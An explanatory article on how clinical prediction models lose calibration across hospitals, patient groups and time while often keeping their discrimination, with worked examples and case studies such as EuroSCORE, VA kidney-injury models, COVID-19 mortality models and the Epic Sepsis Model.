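# Calibration drift in clinical AI across hospitals, patient groups and time

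## What is calibration, and why can it drift while a model still ranks patients well?

A clinical prediction model takes data recorded about a patient, such as age, laboratory values or a scan, and returns a probability. This may be the probability that the patient has a disease now, such as a malignant tumour, or that an event will happen later, such as death within 30 days of surgery. The model can be anything from a regression formula with half a dozen terms to a deep neural network that processes images. Calibration is the agreement between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequency of the outcome. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them have the outcome.

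Calibration is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and how often the outcome occurs in a particular set of patients. Calibration drift is a change in that agreement when the place, patients or period changes but the model does not. A risk score from 2015 returns the same number for the same inputs today, wherever it runs, but patients with a score of 20% may now have the outcome 12% of the time, or 35%. This matters because doctors act on the size of a risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinic that suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, the clinic performs many unnecessary biopsies.

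### Discrimination

Researchers report calibration less often than discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which medical papers also call the c-statistic. Take every possible pair of one patient with the outcome and one without. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher score, with ties counting half:

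AUROC = P(score with outcome > score without) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model predicts risks of 60% and 30% for two patients with a disease, and 40% and 10% for two without it. The patient with the disease has the higher predicted risk in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Dividing every prediction by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.75, although the highest predicted risk is now 0.6%.

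Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point about ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They also took a model with exactly correct probabilities, distorted those probabilities in several ways that kept the patients in the same order, and averaged the results over 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each. The AUROC was 0.746 for the correct model and for every one of these distorted versions, but the ratio of observed to predicted events ranged from 0.40 to 2.30.

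### Measuring calibration

That ratio is the simplest measure of calibration, the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E). With y equal to 1 for a patient who has the outcome and 0 otherwise, and p the predicted probability,

O:E = (sum of y) / (sum of p)

When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women recruited after its development, 434 had a malignant tumour, while the predictions added up to about 353. The O:E was therefore 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than predicted. A value below 1 means the model overestimates risk on average.

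The calibration intercept measures the same sort of error on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that. The analyst fits

logit(true risk) = a + logit(p)

and reads off a, the intercept. Zero is ideal and a positive value means underestimation. For ADNEX a was 0.81. Since e to the power 0.81 is about 2.25, the fit puts the true odds at roughly 2.25 times the predicted odds.

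A model can be right on average and wrong for nearly everybody, because its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. The calibration slope detects this. It is the coefficient b in

logit(true risk) = a + b × logit(p)

and a slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and patients at a predicted 10% have a true risk of 25%. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, observe that a model of this kind may still be reliable for patients in the middle of the range. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too timid. The ADNEX slope was 0.93, with a confidence interval that included 1, so the spread of its predictions was about right and the fault lay in their height.

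The calibration curve plots the observed frequency c(p) = P(outcome | prediction = p) against p across the whole range of predictions. For a calibrated model, c(p) = p, so the curve is a diagonal line. If 40% of the patients with a prediction of 30% have the outcome, the curve is above the diagonal at that point and the model underestimates their risk. Analysts draw the curve by sorting patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or by smoothing. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2024 guidance, prefer the curve to any single number because one model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones. Even when the curve lies on the diagonal, each point is an average over everyone with the same prediction. A stricter standard, "strong" calibration, requires the probabilities to hold for every combination of predictor values, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in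 practice.

The expected calibration error (ECE), which is popular in machine learning, condenses the grouped curve into one figure:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of patients in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

Suppose a model's predictions for 1,000 patients fall into three bins. The first bin has 500 patients, with an average prediction of 5% and an observed frequency of 8%. The second has 300 patients, with 20% predicted and 26% observed, and the third has 200, with 50% predicted and 45% observed. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.043, which does not show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

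The ECE also depends on the number of patients and on the bins. Because the formula takes absolute values, chance differences add up instead of cancelling. If a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for each of ten patients in a bin, two events would match the prediction. But one or three events are together more likely than two, and either leaves a gap of ten percentage points. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 cases and 15 bins of equal width, and the ECE was systematically large. In the 2024 simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the exactly correct model had an average ECE of 0.033 with 1,000 patients.

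Wide bins can instead make ECE too low. A bin that pools equal numbers of patients predicted at 10% and at 30%, all with a true risk of 20%, shows no gap. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample, and that bins with equal numbers of cases give less bias than bins of equal width. More recent work, such as *V-ECE* (2026), replaces the histogram with a classifier fitted to the model's outputs. A model with an ECE of 0.05 at a small clinic and 0.03 at a large hospital may therefore be equally well calibrated at both.

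### When the disease becomes more common

Researchers classify changes between hospitals or periods by the part of the data that changes. Prevalence shift, which the machine-learning literature calls label shift, is a change in how common the outcome is, while patients with it, and patients without it, look as before. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, use the example of a sepsis model that moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. The consequence for each prediction follows from Bayes' theorem:

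odds of disease given the features = (likelihood ratio of the features) × (odds of disease in the population)

The likelihood ratio compares how often these features occur in patients with the disease and in patients without it. It stays the same under prevalence shift, but the population odds rise from 1/9 (10/90) to 1/4 (20/80). That is a factor of 2.25, so every patient's true odds are 2.25 times the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1/9) corresponds to a true risk of 20% (odds of 1/4), and a predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1) corresponds to a true risk of 69% (odds of 2.25).

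A hypothetical model with only three possible scores shows the effect on each measure. Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, and the model is calibrated at hospital A.

| Predicted risk | Hospital A: patients | With disease | Hospital B: patients | With disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4 (1%) | 360 | 8 (2.2%) |
| 10% | 510 | 51 (10%) | 510 | 102 (20%) |
| 50% | 90 | 45 (50%) | 130 | 90 (69%) |
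| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

Hospital B has twice as many sick patients in every row and eight ninths as many healthy ones, a pattern called prevalence shift. The predictions at B add up to about 120 cases against 200 observed, an O:E of 1.67. The ratio is below 2 because more patients at B have high scores, which raises the average prediction a little. The calibration intercept is ln 2.25, or 0.81, and the slope is still 1. The ECE, with each score as a bin, rises from 0 to 0.08.

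The AUROC is 0.80 at both hospitals. It depends only on how scores are distributed among the sick and among the healthy, and neither distribution has changed: at A and at B alike, 45% of the sick and 5% of the healthy have the top score. Correcting the predictions would not alter it either. Multiplying all odds by the same positive number is a strictly increasing transformation, so a patient who ranked above another before the correction ranks above them afterwards. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, states the result generally. If the old prevalence is r and the new one s, a prediction p becomes

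corrected p = (s/r) p / [ (s/r) p + ((1 − s)/(1 − r)) (1 − p) ]

and under prevalence shift the AUROC stays the same. This also supplies a check. If the AUROC at the new hospital differs by more than chance allows, something other than prevalence has changed.

On the probability scale, the size of the error depends on the prediction. A predicted 1% is off by about one percentage point and a predicted 40% by twenty, since the true figure is 60%. In log-odds, every prediction is off by the same 0.81. The derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that any log-odds error the model already had at hospital A stays the same size after the correction, so the formula corrects only for the change in prevalence. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) warn in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the standard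 method for estimating and correcting such a shift assumes a calibrated model, which modern neural networks usually are not.

A better model would have had the same problem. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even a classifier that uses the true probabilities of its original population, the best any classifier could do there, needs the correction once prevalence changes.

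### When the patients change

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients, while the risk for a patient with given features stays the same. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained on elderly patients and then used on a younger population. If it estimates risk correctly for a 45-year-old as well as for an 80-year-old, it stays calibrated, because its predictions are lower in the younger population, where there are fewer cases. Tasche calls this shift "rather benign in principle".

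The benign case requires a model that is correct for all the patients it may be used on. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that a suboptimal classifier can still do worse under covariate shift. Suppose the true risk is 10% for patients in their seventies and 30% for those 80 or older, but a model treats everyone 70 or older as one group. At a hospital with equal numbers of each, it predicts 20% for the group, and 20% have the outcome. At a hospital where three quarters of the group are 80 or older, the model still predicts 20%, but 25% have the outcome. The risk at each age is the same at both hospitals. The model was misspecified from the start, but its errors for the two age groups cancelled out at the first hospital.

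Outcome frequency can rise or fall under both kinds of shift, so a hospital cannot tell from the frequency alone which kind has occurred. If staff use a correct model in a younger population and apply the odds correction because the disease is rarer there, they distort predictions that were already right.

Covariate shift may also lower the AUROC of a perfectly calibrated model, because similar patients are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper cites an external test of 104 cardiovascular models in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of that fall occurred because patients in the test data were more alike.

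### When the same features mean a different risk

Concept shift is a change in the risk of patients with the same recorded features. For example, a hospital might improve its anaesthesia and postoperative care, so that patients whose records would have implied an 8% risk of death now die about 4% of the time. If the improvement halves the odds of death for everyone, the model overestimates every patient's risk and the calibration intercept falls to −0.69, but the ranking stays the same. If it helps only patients with heart failure, their true risk falls but their scores do not, and both the AUROC and the calibration get worse. Concept shift has no standard form, so no formula like the one above can correct it without outcome data from the new setting.

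The three categories overlap in practice. A prevalence shift also changes the risk associated with given features, as the worked example shows, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in outcome prevalence among the causes of concept drift. The category can also depend on what data a hospital records. In the example of patients over 70, the change is a covariate shift if the hospital recorded exact ages. If it recorded only "over 70", the same change is a concept shift, because patients with identical records now have a higher risk.

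### Clinical causes

Van Calster and colleagues conclude in their 2023 paper that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to differences in place and time. This may be because many clinical changes raise or lower risk for most patients together, and a shared shift doesn't change how patients rank.

Case mix is the most familiar cause. Hospitals that follow the same inclusion criteria still receive different patients. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and the mean age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. Baseline risk, the risk that the model's predictors do not account for, also changes over time, for example with the influenza season or as prevention and diet change over decades.

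Treatment changes outcomes for patients whose records look the same, and a model's predictions can affect who is treated. If staff treat the patients with high predictions and the treatment works, fewer of them have the event. The model then appears to overestimate risk, even if its predictions were right for patients left untreated.

A model's inputs depend on how clinicians and hospitals measure and code them. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of the variation in recorded use of hormonal therapy came from differences between the clinicians who assessed them. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model trained on rough measurements can even do worse when given more precise ones. In electronic records, even the timing of a laboratory test reflects local habit.

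Equipment matters for assays and especially for images. One deep-learning model for hip fracture had an AUROC of 0.78 on its test radiographs. The AUROC was 0.67 when fracture and non-fracture cases were matched on age, sex, pain and other patient variables, and 0.52, barely better than chance, when they were also matched on hospital variables such as scanner model and order priority. The model's ranking depended largely on circumstances that another hospital would not share, so using it elsewhere would probably damage discrimination as well as calibration.

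The definition of the outcome can differ too. A systematic review of 27 studies of delirium models found that methods of detecting delirium ranged from structured bedside tests to later chart review, and that some studies checked patients once a day while others checked more often. The reported incidence varied widely as a result. A ward that starts checking twice a day will probably find more delirium among equally sick patients, which will raise its O:E.

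## How much does calibration change over the years?

Some of these causes build up over decades, and others appear within weeks. Researchers measure their combined effect by testing one unchanged model on patients from successive years. Heart surgery has one of the largest records of this kind because national registries collect both risk factors and deaths.

### Heart surgery from 2001 to 2019

EuroSCORE is a regression formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, using factors such as age, heart function and the urgency of the operation. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) applied its logistic version to 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. Mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% over the decade, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The O:E fell by about 7% a year,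 from 0.76 to 0.37, so by 2011 the formula predicted almost three deaths for each one that occurred. If the error was the same for everyone on the odds scale, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% had a true risk of roughly 8%. The AUROC meanwhile varied between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

Predicted risk rose because the patients changed. Their mean age went from 64.6 to 67.2, and the share of operations that were coronary bypass grafts alone fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. If patients with a given score had kept dying at the 2001 rate, the rise in average score would have increased mortality by about a third, to roughly 5.6%. Actual mortality was half that, so the risk of death at a given score had fallen nationally, which is a form of concept shift.

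The registry data show that baseline risk fell and that the formula did not adjust for it, but the reasons for the fall have to be inferred. Van Calster and colleagues report a suggestion by Hickey and colleagues that better anaesthesia, surgery and postoperative care may have made surgeons more willing to operate. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers 15 years of a national series, found that mortality among patients in their eighties halved to 4.4% while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. It credits better perioperative care, but adds that people of that age may be fitter than they used to be. More thorough recording of risk factors could also have raised the predictions without any change in the patients.

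The fall varied between patients. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (2013), Hickey, Grant and colleagues let the weight of each risk factor change over time. Urgency kept roughly the weight it had in the fixed model, while poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to add less risk. Correcting only the average would therefore have left errors for some groups of patients.

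The loss of calibration led to a new version, EuroSCORE II, published in 2012. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Across quarters, the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 and the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.89. The model overestimated mortality throughout, but its performance did not change substantially over the seven years, even though the share of elective operations fell from 75% to 54%. Some of the variation between quarters was probably noise, because with an average of 103 deaths per quarter, chance alone can shift the ratio by nearly 20% in either direction.

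EuroSCORE II was miscalibrated in the Netherlands from the first year of the study and did not drift much further. In the data used to develop the model, however, observed mortality had been slightly above the prediction, at 4.18% against 3.95%. Those data came from 43 countries, so the Dutch miscalibration may reflect a difference between countries, an improvement in surgery before 2013, or both. Missing data make a small trend harder to see, as about 36% of patients lacked at least one value, with more gaps in the first two years. Van Dijk and colleagues filled in the missing values statistically.

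### Seven methods on the same patients

EuroSCORE is a conventional regression model, and a more flexible model might stay calibrated for longer. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, using admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They built seven models on the 2003 admissions to predict sudden loss of kidney function acquired in hospital. The methods included logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network. They then tested every model, unchanged, on admissions from each of the next nine years.

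Discrimination remained stable, with AUROCs of about 0.75, but all seven models came to overestimate risk. The incidence of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have ended with an O:E of 0.81. The patients were also getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which may have raised predictions while the true rate fell. Overestimation grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network, which also remained calibrated over ranges of risk that covered more of the admissions.

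*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, repeated the comparison for death within 30 days of admission. The group built seven models on 2006 admissions and followed them from 2007 to 2013. Every model again kept its discrimination, but only the neural network stayed calibrated. The random forest and a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, drifted less than most of the regressions.

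To explain the differences, Davis and colleagues compared the drift with changes in the data. For kidney injury, overestimation followed the falling event rate, and the methods diverged as the associations between predictors and outcome changed. For mortality, the 2018 paper links drift to case mix, not to the event rate. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that covers both outcomes, attributes the growing overestimation in all models to declining event rates. These explanations rest on correlations between trends over a handful of years, so their disagreement is unsurprising.

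The case-mix result has a plausible mechanism. A plain logistic regression assumes that each risk factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Where that is wrong, a change in case mix can expose the error, as in the example of the patients over 70. Random forests and neural networks can fit curves and combinations of factors, so they have fewer such errors. An L2 penalty limits how far chance patterns in the training data can influence the coefficients, but it doesn't add this flexibility. This suggests that some of the drift in the other regressions came from overfitting.

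The kidney result is harder to explain. If better care lowers everyone's risk, it should harm a neural network's calibration as much as a regression's. Perhaps changes in the recorded features, such as medication, explained part of the fall in risk, and only the flexible methods captured this. Neither study tested that explanation.

The ranking of methods doesn't hold everywhere, either. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, cites a hospital readmission study by Iwagami and colleagues in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope near 1 in later periods. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. A slope below 1 can reflect overfitting that was present from the start, so these results don't prove that the tree models lost calibration faster. But a hospital can't assume that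 a machine-learning model will need less attention than a regression.

The VA group later compared updating strategies on the same cohort and built a drift detector, which Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) describe in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*.

### Two German hospitals

The VA cohorts ended in 2012 and 2013. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds newer models and the pandemic years. The researchers trained three transformers, a type of neural network, for each of two hospitals to predict acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis. Hospital M is a community hospital in Nürtingen, with test data from 2018 to 2021. Hospital H is a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, with test data from 2019 to 2021. The study used only past records,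 and some of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, which develops the models.

No AUROC differed significantly between years. But the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium at hospital M moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks, and the sepsis curve at hospital H shifted slightly. The curves for kidney injury did not shift at either hospital. The evidence for these shifts comes mostly from visual inspection of the curves, since the ECE did not clearly increase over the years.

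Kidney injury was much more common than sepsis or delirium, so its curves might have looked steadier only because they were based on more events. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues checked this by removing kidney patients at random and, separately, by artificially lowering the incidence. The curves did not shift in either case. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the labels explain the difference. The kidney injury labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory values, while the sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, which change with coding policy.

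The study also left out a period in which drift was likely. Recorded delirium at hospital H had risen as staff made an effort to recognise it, so the researchers dropped all cases from before 2017 to avoid mislabelled patients. That is sensible when training a model, but a model already in use on the wards in 2016 would have been exposed to the rise in recorded cases.

The sepsis models changed a lot while their AUROC stayed level. The alert rate is the share of cases whose predicted risk crossed a fixed threshold.

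| Sepsis model | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital M: incidence | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Hospital M: alert rate | 11.86% | 13.12% | 14.65% | 17.17% |
| Hospital M: AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Hospital H: incidence | – | 3.70% | 3.86% | 3.89% |
| Hospital H: alert rate | – | 12.82% | 12.47% | 12.79% |
| Hospital H: AUROC | – | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 |

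At hospital M, sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model flagged 45% more patients. It flagged about seven patients for each patient with sepsis in 2018 and about ten in 2021. The share of sepsis cases it missed stayed stable, so nearly all the additional alerts were false. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the cause was probably the growing number of observations in each patient's record. But records also grew at hospital H, where the alert rate did not change, so longer records cannot be the whole explanation.

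Despite the additional alerts, the researchers found no significant change in net benefit, which counts true positives per patient and subtracts false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of patients and t is the threshold. The sepsis threshold at hospital M was 2.67%, so a false alert counts for about 1/36 as much as a correctly flagged patient. The alert rate rose by 53 per 1,000 patients. If all of these extra alerts were false, they would do as much harm as missing 1.5 patients with sepsis. This estimate depends on the weight of 1/36 being right, and that weight does not account for nurses who start to ignore alerts.

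### What a non-significant test can show

The conclusion that the German models remained useful rests on p-values above 0.05. Such p-values mean that the data are compatible with no change, but the data may be equally compatible with a change large enough to matter, particularly when the outcome affects fewer than 2% of patients. The tests on the AUROC also could not have detected a loss of calibration that left the ranking of patients unchanged, however large the sample.

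*Validation of a predictive model for hospital-acquired acute kidney injury* (2023) tested one model on patients from three phases of the COVID-19 pandemic. It used the estimated calibration index, which summarises the distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The index was 0.02 in the first phase, 0.08 during the Delta variant and 0.12 during Omicron. The p-value for each later phase against the first was 0.10, and the paper concludes that the model remained accurate. But the point estimate had grown sixfold by Omicron, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.47, so the deterioration could have been trivial or severe.

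To show that a model is stable, researchers would have to state beforehand the largest change they would accept, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. They did not do this in any of the tests described here. The German results are better evidence against a collapse in performance than against moderate drift.

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

The pandemic abruptly changed hospital populations for reasons unrelated to the models, which made it a natural experiment. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues cite reports from the United States that a sepsis model's alert rate more than doubled from its pre-pandemic level, and that a hospital had to shut down its alert system. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) attributes the changed alert patterns to data set shift, a general term for changes in patients or practice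 that make a model perform worse.

Alerts can surge even when a model remains well calibrated. Severe COVID-19 causes fever, rapid breathing and organ failure, which are also signs of sepsis, and the infection can itself lead to sepsis. Hospitals also postponed planned admissions, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the flagged patients were at higher risk, the model was working as intended. Checking this requires comparing predictions with outcomes, and an alert count does not include outcomes. The distinction may have mattered little to the hospital that shut its system down, since staff have limited time for alerts, whether or not they are accurate.

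The researchers in the German study saw no surge. At hospital H, the alert rate stayed flat, and the sepsis model missed fewer cases during the pandemic than before. At hospital M, alerts had already begun to rise in 2019, which is evidence against COVID-19 being the only cause. But the steepest increase came between 2020 and 2021, and two years of pre-pandemic data are too few to tell how far the earlier trend would have continued without the pandemic. Annual figures could also hide a surge that lasted a few weeks.

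The German and American findings need not conflict. The models were different, and the German heart centre and community hospital may have admitted quite different patients than the American hospital did at the height of an outbreak. The pandemic reached all of these hospitals, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

### Gradual and abrupt drift

EuroSCORE lost its calibration gradually over ten years, as surgery and its patients changed. A pandemic or a new coding system can alter a model's inputs within weeks. A yearly check will find gradual drift before it has grown far, but may leave abrupt drift undetected for months. Davis and colleagues concluded from the VA kidney study that hospitals should respond to periods of rapid drift and not rely only on annual or biannual updates.

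Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, tried to prepare a model for both gradual and sudden change. They used the records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, from 2005 to 2021 to predict suicide attempts within a year. During that time the hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, so the same diagnosis was recorded under a new code. They also simulated 15 periods in which the effects of 100 predictors changed gradually, with a sudden change of adjustable size in the eighth.

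Their method, ADAPT, fits a separate model to each past period and one to the present. It treats weighted mixtures of these models as possible futures, discards those that fit current patients poorly, and chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across the rest. Xiong and colleagues report that it was more stable than the alternatives across the coding change and the pandemic. Its protection depends on the future resembling some mixture of the past, and a new disease or scanner may not fit that pattern. Breast-screening AI processed images from new machines of this kind between 2016 and 2023. The simulations also measured performance by the AUROC, which does not measure calibration and which stayed stable for EuroSCORE for ten years.

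A model can also contribute to gradual drift. ACP Internist describes a simulation based on intensive-care data in which using models to predict kidney injury and death could impair the performance of models already in place. The simulation shows that this feedback is possible, but not how large it is on a real ward.

The most recent evidence comes from *Validation is not enough* (July 2026), which studied systems in actual use. It found that calibration declined earlier and further than discrimination, with slopes and intercepts drifting substantially while AUROCs remained acceptable for long periods. This agrees with the older studies, but the paper differs from them on the causes. Calibration loss was associated with more missing inputs, later arrival of data and changes in which features were available, and these changes often preceded it. Its associations with changes in demographics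 and outcome frequency were weaker and less consistent.

These findings are also associations. A hospital that reorganises a ward may change its patients, treatments and data feed in the same month. The older studies could hardly have found a data-feed problem, because researchers assembled the EuroSCORE and VA data after the fact, when a laboratory result that had arrived six hours late looked the same in the record as one that had arrived on time.

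## How much does calibration differ from one hospital to another?

To compare hospitals, researchers apply one unchanged model at many sites. The COVID-19 pandemic led to an unusually large comparison, because research groups had published at least 39 models for predicting death among infected patients. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested eight of them on nearly 47,000 hospital patients from 18 countries, grouped into 27 clusters that were each a hospital, a cohort or a country.

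### One COVID-19 model in 24 clusters

The Wang clinical model, developed in Wuhan, estimates the risk of dying in hospital from age, history of hypertension and history of heart disease. The researchers could test it in 24 clusters from 16 countries. The O:E pooled across the clusters was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.82), so on average 35% fewer patients died than the model predicted. The pooled AUROC was 0.77.

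Reducing all predictions by about a third might not correct them at a particular hospital, because the 95% prediction interval for the O:E ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A prediction interval gives the range in which the result for a new cluster will probably fall, whereas a confidence interval shows how precisely the study has estimated the average. If the average predicted risk at a new hospital is 20%, actual mortality could be anywhere from about 5% to 38%.

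The two intervals come from the same analysis, which assumes that the logarithm of the O:E varies between clusters around a mean μ with standard deviation τ:

confidence interval = μ ± t × SE

prediction interval = μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the uncertainty in the mean, and t is a multiplier slightly above 2 for 24 clusters. Working backwards from the published intervals gives an SE of about 0.11 and a τ of about 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, a cluster one standard deviation from the mean has an O:E of about 1.65 times the average, or the average divided by 1.65. Data from more clusters would shrink the SE towards zero but not τ, because τ describes real differences between places.

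By the same calculation, roughly one new cluster in five would have an O:E above 1, so the model would underestimate risk there. If every hospital multiplied its predictions by 0.65, the average O:E would be 1, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.35 to 2.9. Another of the eight models, by Xie and colleagues, had a nearly perfect pooled O:E of 0.96, but its prediction interval was 0.21 to 4.28. Large errors in opposite directions had cancelled out, although the interval is also wide because only nine clusters had the data to test it.

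By contrast, the Wang model's predictions were too extreme by a similar amount almost everywhere, with a pooled calibration slope of 0.50 and a prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66. This suggests a fault in the model itself, and de Jong and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause. One shared correction to the slope could help at most sites, but correcting the average level of risk requires local data. The researchers conclude that each country, or even each centre, probably needs its own intercept.

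The pooled O:E of 0.65 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The original paper did not give the model's intercept, so the researchers had to approximate it from a nomogram, a chart for reading off risks. An error in that approximation would shift the O:E in the same direction in every cluster, with little effect on the spread between clusters. Some of that spread also comes from change over time. Tongji Hospital in Wuhan contributed patients from January and February 2020, while King's College Hospital in London contributed patients up to March 2021, after treatment had improved.

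### A sepsis model tuned at each site

Hospitals often adjust a commercial model to their own data before they use it. The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic record software. Its second version combines many decision trees and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients.

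To compare the sites, the researchers found, at each site, the cut-off that flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged encounters in which the patient developed sepsis.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
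| Sepsis incidence after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases with onset in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

PPV depends on both incidence and specificity. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Michigan's PPV was low mostly because many patients without sepsis triggered alerts. With Emory's specificity, Michigan's PPV would have been about 0.30.

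A perfectly calibrated model can need different cut-offs at different hospitals to reach the same sensitivity, so the difference between a cut-off of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory isn't enough to show miscalibration. Sensitivity depends on how scores are distributed among the patients with sepsis, and some hospitals have more patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise. In this hypothetical example, the predicted risks are exactly right at both hospitals.

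| Predicted risk | Hospital X: patients | With sepsis | Hospital Y: patients | With sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 400 | 20 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 310 | 50 | 520 | 50 |

At hospital X, a cut-off of 50% finds 30 of the 50 sepsis cases. Hospital Y has to lower its cut-off to 20% to find 30 cases. At these cut-offs, the positive predictive value is 50% at X and 25% at Y, although neither hospital has a calibration problem.

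The four real sites fit this explanation. Their cut-offs rise in the same order as the share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues suggest that the model recognises sepsis acquired outside hospital more easily. But four sites are too few to establish the pattern. They are also hard to compare because local tuning produced four slightly different models, and the same score may not mean the same thing in each. The supplement has calibration curves, but the main results give no slope or O:E for any site. The study is therefore strong evidence that operating points differ between hospitals, but much weaker evidence of how much calibration differs.

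Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a higher score means a higher risk but is not an absolute probability. They tested the untuned version of the score on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. It had a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%. The same cut-off would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

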